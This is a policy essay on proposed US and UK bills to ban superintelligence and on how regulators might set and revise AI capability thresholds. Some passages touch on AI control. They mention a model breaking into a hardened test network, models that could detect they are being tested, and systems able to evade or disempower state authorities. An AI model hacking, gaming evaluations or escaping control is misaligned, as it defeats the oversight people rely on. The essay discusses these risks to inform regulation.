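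### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, is sponsoring a bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition, which does not mention human performance, is close to what people fear about superintelligence and avoids arguments about what intelligence is.

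Three kinds of precursor get different treatment:

- **Resources**, which for now means computing capacity. Designated suppliers must record who uses their computing, how much, and for what purpose if they know it. The bill sets no cap on the amount.
- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Developers must take precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data.
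- **Accelerants**, which for now means automated AI research. Pursuing it intentionally would be a crime.

The table compares the two bills.

| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading state authorities |
| Precursors | Any one of six traits makes a system illegal | Developers must avoid improving four skills; automated AI research is a crime |
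| Compute | Pause at $10^{25}$ operations | Suppliers keep records; no limit |
| State of mind | Reckless as well as intentional violations | The same for development; intent only for deployment |
| Largest penalty | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| How the ban ends | It is permanent | No procedure for lifting it |

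The British bill rules out the defence that a superintelligence would be beneficial. A court deciding whether a developer was reckless would count only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence from being developed, not those meant to make it safe once it existed, so a developer who had solved the control problem would still be guilty.

### What each definition covers

GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, is a good test case for both bills. Whether it beats people in "most domains or tasks" depends on whether it is compared with average adults or the best specialists, because it would beat an average adult in many more subjects.

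The answer also depends on how someone divides the domains. Suppose a model beats people at mathematics, programming and law but loses at visual perception, long-term memory, social judgment and navigation. It wins in three of seven domains, which is less than half. If a prosecutor splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same model wins in five of nine and meets the definition of superintelligence.

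The precursor ban covers Astra more clearly, since hacking into computers is one of the listed traits. The sponsors seem to agree, writing in a September press release quoted by Reason that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Companies have reported much the same. According to GovAI, AI was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

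So a bill that its sponsors present as a ban on future systems would probably outlaw leading products already on sale. Because the bill covers possession, it could also apply to a university that had downloaded a strong open-weight model.

Astra is probably not a superintelligence under the British definition. It can break into an undefended company network, but it is far from being able to make the army or the police ineffective. A prosecutor could stretch "circumvent" to cover a model that helps criminals evade the police, and the drafters could prevent this by deleting the word. Astra does have the hacking skill, but the bill restricts improving that skill further and doesn't ban systems that already have it. British customers could therefore keep using Astra, while British developers would have to avoid building a system that is better at hacking.

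| System | American definition of superintelligence | American precursor ban | British definition of superintelligence | British precursor rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Arguable | Covered | Probably not covered | Use allowed; improvement restricted |
| Chess program better than any person | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| System that is superhuman at hacking and poor at everything else | Covered only if it could disempower humanity | Covered | Covered if it could disable a state authority | Use allowed unless it is a superintelligence; improvement restricted |
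| Half-trained frontier model | Not covered until it has the abilities | Covered once it shows one trait | Developer may already be guilty | Precautions apply from the start |

Under the British bill's definition (third row), a "superintelligence" doesn't have to be generally intelligent. A swarm of autonomous drones that could defeat the British army might qualify. If it did, the Ministry of Defence couldn't build one either, because the bill binds the Crown.

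The British bill handles partly trained models better. It punishes activities designed to develop a superintelligence, or carried out with reckless disregard for that risk, so police could act before the system existed. The American definition depends on what a system can do, so until a system has those capabilities, only the precursor ban and the pause could apply. The pause would miss efficient models trained with less compute, such as Kimi K2.5.

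### What researchers mean by AGI and superintelligence

Researchers' definitions are more precise about the comparison with humans. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The paper rates generality separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI. The American bill's phrase about beating human performance could mean any level from "competent" to superintelligence.

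*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, and an AGI needs all of them. GPT-5 scored 57%. A model that far exceeded a well-educated adult in seven of the ten abilities but had almost no long-term memory would fall short of AGI on this scale. It could already be a superintelligence under the American bill, because it would beat people in most domains.

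OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is very close to the American bill's definition of superintelligence. If OpenAI announced that it had built AGI in this sense, a prosecutor could quote the announcement as evidence that it had built what the bill bans.

Congress could borrow the stricter definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That would clearly exclude current models, but a system could become impossible to control long before it met the definition. It might, for instance, excel at hacking and persuasion but be mediocre at unrelated tasks. The British approach of defining the system by its ability to defeat human authority is better for this reason, although nobody can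 safely test for that ability directly. Any enforceable ban will therefore depend mostly on its precursor rules, which are also the parts of the bills that affect ordinary AI development most.

### Vague crimes and long sentences

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened defendants' sentences if their earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical case and guess its danger. Deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence requires an even harder guess. The listed traits are more specific, but they have no thresholds, even though almost every chatbot can deceive someone.

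The British bill has a different problem, which is its broad definition of recklessness. Under English criminal law, people are normally reckless only if they saw a risk and unreasonably took it. Under the bill, they can also be reckless if they fail to give the risk "due consideration" and a reasonable person with the same expertise would have acted differently. That standard is closer to negligence, yet the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

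Suppose a company trains a better coding assistant, and the assistant's success rate on a hacking test rises from 20% to 30%. If an expert would call that a meaningful increase, the bill presumes a substantial risk that the company was helping to develop a superintelligence. Programmers and hackers use many of the same skills, so the presumption could apply to most new coding models.

Supporters can reply that the government would first have to publish the required precautions, with its reasons, and keep the burden proportionate to the risk. The bill also reduces liability for people who report accidents. These protections are useful, and a procedure for getting an official ruling before training would add another. The draft also needs routine corrections, because its penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection and so doesn't apply to that offence as written.

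### The benefits of going ahead

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A ban limited to superintelligence would leave most present benefits alone, but the precursor ban would not, because security teams also want models that can find and exploit software flaws, to use for defence.

How much people would lose by waiting for superintelligence depends on the risk of building it now. Suppose, generously, that it would prevent ten million deaths a year. If building it now carried a 3% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be

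$$0.03 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 240 \text{ million deaths},$$

which equals the lives lost in 24 years of delay. With a chance of 0.38%, the figure is about 30 million deaths, or three years. These are the two median estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 from the 2022 forecasting tournament, borrowed here for a somewhat different question. The sum assumes that waiting removes the danger, which it may not, and it ignores everyone who would otherwise be born later, which would favour waiting much longer. Even so, someone who accepts the lower estimate and looks only at people alive today could reasonably support a ban of a few years and oppose a permanent one.

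### Developers abroad

The British bill applies only to activities in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind researchers could not direct a prohibited project from London, even if the computers were in America. A separate team in California could continue the work, and British companies could then buy the resulting model as long as it wasn't a superintelligence. A ban in Britain alone would mostly move the research elsewhere, so ControlAI treats the domestic law as a first step.

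An American ban would do far more, because most of the leading developers are American. But China is currently about four months behind, so a longer pause could give it the lead. Overtaking might take more than four months, though, because Chinese developers have learned partly from American models.

President Trump made the strongest political use of this point in September, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reports. But the country that builds a superintelligence first doesn't win anything if nobody can control it. The race argument holds only if the control problem is solved in time, and supporters of a ban dispute that it will be.

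### Lifting the ban

A ban could stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. Scientists might never reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe, because the most relevant evidence would come from systems close to it, and the precursor rules would stop people from building those systems.

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. The moratorium was voluntary and narrow, and researchers could make the experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers can study how to control weaker models, but they can't be confident that the results will hold for much stronger ones.

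A legislature could at least name a scientific body to report every two years on whether the conditions had been met, and require a vote on its findings. Neither bill has such a procedure. Without one, both a ban and its repeal would depend on the habits and politics of whoever was in office.

### An international agreement and how to verify it

Both bills would make an international ban official policy. The British bill, which is more detailed, would require the home secretary to seek a treaty that included inspections, limits on precursors and measures to persuade other countries to join, and to hold ministerial meetings at least twice a year.

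Inspectors can count chips, though they can't look for superintelligence itself. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023, can do about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training, or roughly $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ in a year. A run of $10^{25}$ operations within a year would take about 800 of them. They would use about a megawatt, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, so satellites would be unlikely to pick them out. A run of $10^{26}$ operations in a month would need nearly 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts, which is very hard to hide.

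A treaty with a low limit would need records of who owns the chips. In November 2025 MIRI, a nonprofit campaigning for a halt, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The two thresholds are consistent, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. But enforcing them would require inspecting a vast number of ordinary computer rooms, and better algorithms would keep lowering the amount of compute needed to reach a given capability.

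Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments can trace new chips fairly easily. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and a state could hide some of them. The British bill would also let inspectors enter premises before they have proof of an offence. They could test a system while the company was forbidden to watch, which would make it harder for the company to prepare its model for the test. The bill calls these visits "challenge inspections", a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member requested one in that treaty's first 25 years, so a legal right to inspect does not guarantee that governments will use it.

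Agreements short of a full ban are also worth preparing for. Representative Ro Khanna has urged the United States and China to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". The RAND Corporation recommends that the United States keep its options open and develop technology to verify possible agreements (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). This technology would be useful whether governments eventually wanted a ban, a compute limit or only advance notice of large training runs.

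### How likely the bills are to pass

The American bill has almost no chance of passing before this Congress ends on 3 January. Republicans control both chambers, Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress has failed to pass much milder rules. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. But the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

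In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories make up only about one in twenty members of Parliament, and bills like this rarely become law if the government opposes them. The campaign continued in October, when the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for restrictions on advanced AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

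A narrower American bill is more plausible. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in that act, which doesn't define it.

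## Setting thresholds before the systems exist, and revising them

A legislature that wants to ban, license or monitor advanced AI has to write thresholds for systems that nobody has built yet. Thresholds set early are based on guesses, but the harm may come first if the legislature waits for better evidence. Any threshold will probably need changing, so the law also needs a workable way to change it.

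### How far models advance during a rulemaking

METR tracks AI progress by measuring time horizons. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

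If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in $t$ months. The table applies this formula to several legal timetables. The last column uses the slower doubling time of about 6.5 months that METR (2026) estimated in January for the whole period since 2019.

| Timetable | Length | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review before a release | 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
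| A rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act | 180 days | 3.1-fold | 1.9-fold |
| A law that takes a year and a half | 18 months | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| Longest gap between threshold reviews under the FRONTIER Act | 2 years | 100-fold | 13-fold |

A law can realistically take eighteen months to come into force after it passes. New York's legislature, for example, passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

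METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would put growth over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold. One plausible kind of error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

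A threefold longer time horizon doesn't make a model three times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems went from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks are self-contained, computer-scored problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide no direct evidence of whether a model could help a novice grow a virus. A model that can't do a week's work could still give someone the one correct answer they need about a pathogen. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning about how quickly a rule's assumptions become outdated.

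A threshold based on a benchmark score can become outdated quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of math problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. About fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If the RAISE Act had used a Tier 4 score as a threshold, the test would have stopped distinguishing between the strongest models before the law took effect.

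### Four ways to get a threshold wrong

Even people with excellent data can forecast AI progress badly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so she considered her prediction much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR, where she works, measured up to 27 hours in November. METR had changed its tasks by then and the year isn't over, but so far her January forecast looks better than her correction. A regulator who reset a threshold in March to match her correction might have set it almost four times too high.

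Other forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called AI's speed-up of AI research "very unexpected" in their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect that in 2027 some company will have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones. The most bullish had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They revised their forecasts because of METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic.

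Thresholds also fail when test scores poorly predict performance outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task their models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, because he converted scores on another index into time horizons. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so some of the gap is real.

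The gap between test scores and harm may differ from the gap between test scores and useful work, because an employee needs an assistant that is usually right, while an attacker can discard nine failed attempts and use the tenth. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much ordinary work a model can do, but weaker evidence that they exaggerate the danger.

A saturated test causes another kind of error, because it can't establish how far above the threshold a model is. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, the company and the regulator could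 have cited the same result for opposite conclusions. METR published results on harder tasks six months later. Such tasks take a lot of labor to make, because having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks requires 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Finally, a threshold or deadline comes under pressure as companies approach it. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It postponed some of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only gave Brussels more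 time.

The Omnibus postponed a date but left the capability thresholds unchanged, and the Commission's enforcement powers over frontier models began on schedule. The delay was also reasonable, since the technical standards that companies needed were late. Anthropic, too, had an argument for narrowing its own security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4. Outsiders often can't tell whether a standard changed for a good reason or because a deadline was approaching.

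### Too low or too high

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that a low threshold disrupts safe work, while a high one lets danger through. How much of each to accept depends on what a developer must do when it crosses the threshold.

Suppose a safeguard costs $c$ and would prevent damage $L$, say \$30 billion, if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguard is worth applying when the probability of danger is above $c/L$.

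| Duty (invented costs) | Cost | Worth applying if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the regulator | $100,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Access for vetted users only | $300 million | 1 in 100 |
| No release | $15 billion | 1 in 2 |

If a law attaches all three duties to the same level of ability, the regulator will either receive too few reports or block too many useful models. A low threshold for reporting and higher ones for restrictions would be better.

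The calculation leaves out how hard it is to correct a mistake, and that difficulty is a reason to set a lower threshold for restricting open release. Excessive caution can also be hard to reverse. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), a LawAI essay, warns that regulation tends to remain after the reasons for it are gone. It argues that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented.

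### Safety margins and early warnings

A regulator can allow for delay by setting an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. The margin has to cover the progress that models make between one test and the next, plus the progress they make while everyone prepares a response. If tests are $T$ months apart and the response takes $R$ months, the margin should be a factor of at least

$$2^{(T+R)/d}.$$

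Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards become necessary at a time horizon of 100 hours. If tests are three months apart and a response takes six months, the time horizon could grow for nine months before safeguards are in place. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of $2^{9/3.6} \approx 5.7$ in that time, so the warning should come at about 18 hours. METR (2026) estimated that its choice of tasks often makes its measurements uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Allowing for that lowers the warning to about 9 hours, which Opus 4.6 had apparently passed by February 2026.

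With a wide margin, the warning comes almost immediately and then stays on, so people get used to it and the regulator still doesn't know when to act. Shortening the delay is more useful. If tests are monthly and developers can switch on safeguards within a month, the margin falls to about 1.5 and the warning comes at 68 hours, or 34 after allowing for measurement error.

The right margin also depends on the danger. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. A margin based on software tasks could therefore be wrong for biology, and abilities that appear suddenly could exceed any margin.

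### Giving an agency the power to change thresholds

An agency can usually change a threshold faster than a legislature can. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but the bill's threshold would still have been badly outdated, and changing it would have required another bill.

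*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state published in 2025, recommended thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for any threshold that determines which companies need an audit.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold, and add other indicators, through a "delegated act". A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. But Winter and Bullock point out that the Act regulates models instead of companies, and only new legislation could change that.

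Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Under Secretary of Commerce could only raise the thresholds. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that there would be a review at least every two years. The one-way power reassures small companies that the law won't suddenly expand to cover them. But lowering the compute threshold, the change most likely to matter for safety, would require an act of Congress. Congress could safely let the Under Secretary lower it too, because Congress can already overturn a federal agency's rule by joint resolution.

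Delegation works only if the agency is competent and can resist pressure. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An official who can lower a threshold after an accident can just as easily raise one to please a company. Publishing the evidence for each change would help, as would barring changes from applying to a model already under review.

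### Leaving the details to standards bodies

Legislators can also leave the thresholds to a technical standards body. Engineers from companies, universities and governments agree on a measurable requirement, and the law presumes that any company meeting it has complied. The engineers know the subject better than legislators, and can revise the requirement without amending the law.

Standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards under the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the delay became a main argument for the Omnibus. Companies can also afford to send the most engineers to the meetings. The independent experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for frontier models finished in less than a year, so a small appointed group is probably more practical for thresholds that need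 frequent revision.

### Expiry dates and conditional start dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a rule, but the rule may lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. In July 2023 the US House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme for securing high-risk chemical plants against terrorism, but the Senate didn't act in time and the programme expired days later.

A safer design lets the threshold expire but keeps the duty attached to it. For instance, a threshold could lapse after a year unless the agency had reviewed it, and a stricter fallback would replace it. Companies would then have a reason to want the review done on time. The fallback would have to be tolerable, since it might apply for months.

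A law can also take effect when a specified event occurs instead of on a fixed date. LawAI proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In its example, an export rule for risky models would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify covered models. The system's false positive and false negative rates could not exceed 1% each, and an evaluation could cost at most $10,000.

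This would keep costs low for small companies and spare legislators from guessing a date. But LawAI acknowledges that nothing in the example forces the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration that opposed the rule could delay it indefinitely. A deadline for the decision would partly fix this. More fundamentally, a dangerous model could arrive before there is a cheap and accurate way to identify it, and the model might detect that it is being tested.

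### Duties of care in place of numbers

The stalled Senate draft would have avoided numerical thresholds by giving developers a general duty to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable care changes with technology, so legislators would not have had to amend the law to keep it current.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for the loss of two barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few other tugs carried radios for that purpose, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer under a similar duty couldn't defend weak monitoring simply by showing that its competitors' monitoring was just as weak.

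But the court decided four years after the barges sank. A duty of care mostly works through damages paid after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Developers also don't know beforehand what a judge will consider reasonable. A duty of care covers dangers that nobody thought to measure, so it is a good complement to numerical thresholds but a poor replacement for them.

### One threshold through a full revision

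A hypothetical rule requires developers to restrict a model to vetted users if it takes over a defended test network in at least 50% of runs.

1. **Signal, day 0.** A developer reports that criminals used its model to take over a water company's network. The model had scored 20%, well below the threshold. The criminals simply tried ten times, which gave them a chance of success of $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$.
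2. **Review, days 1 to 30.** The agency repeats the test and confirms the score, so the fault is in the threshold. It decides that an attacker with ten tries should succeed less than half the time. Solving $1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.5$ gives $p \approx 6.7\%$.
3. **Decision, day 31.** The agency proposes a threshold of 5%, to leave some margin, and publishes its reasoning. An interim rule applies the new figure to new releases for 90 days at most.
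4. **Notice, days 31 to 120.** Companies and the public have 45 days to comment. A security firm objects that its defensive tools would become unavailable to small hospitals, so the agency adds a quick approval route for them. The final rule takes effect on day 120 and also covers models already on sale.
5. **Appeal.** A developer that thinks the figure is arbitrary has 30 days to go to court. The threshold stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. If the agency ignored important evidence, the court sends the rule back for another decision.

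At the current doubling time, the time horizon would roughly double in those 120 days, but would grow by only about a fifth before the interim rule. Most of the time saved therefore comes from the interim rule. That rule also lets the agency act before hearing from the public, which is why it has to expire. The second step assumes the ten attempts are independent, so 5% may still be too high, and the agency should review that figure after a year.

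The FRONTIER Act would probably allow a change like this one, through the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets for safety frameworks.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Supporters of waiting can point to rules that soon became outdated. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping until the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. The writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation" for AI, under which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Naam's data also support waiting, because if models are much less useful in real work than their scores suggest, governments may have more time than the time-horizon trend implies.

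Supporters of precaution argue that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs a large but finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it is enough to decide policy. Restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the risk if authoritarian states kept developing it, and advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

One proposal, "radical optionality", is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost any amount of money on preparing to regulate well. They would hire experts, test models, require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers and secure model weights. The proposal is based on four assumptions: transformative AI, with effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's, could arrive within ten years; nobody knows what form it will take; it will need some government oversight; and building the necessary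 institutions takes years.

This is a strong argument for funding government expertise, which would be useful under almost any later policy, but a less convincing one for postponing other rules. If institutions take years to build and the time horizon grows a hundredfold in two years, the institutions may not be ready when governments need them. An expert agency without legal powers could also foresee a dangerous release but be unable to stop it. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers because governments can abuse them, and the export-control letter to Anthropic two months later gave that concern some support.

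The essay appeared in April 2026, before the summer's incidents. In August, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and a well-defined government response "in place before the next major incident".

Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if the evidence will arrive. Companies hold most of it and can keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's assessment. Without duties to report and to allow testing, the public may get its first clear evidence from an accident. Those duties are light enough to impose now, even if the forecasts behind them are wrong. Bans and refusals are far more burdensome, so the case for waiting to impose them is much stronger, at least for models that a government can still switch off. A legislature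 can reduce the risk of waiting by passing the stricter rule now and having it take effect only when a model reaches a stated level of ability.
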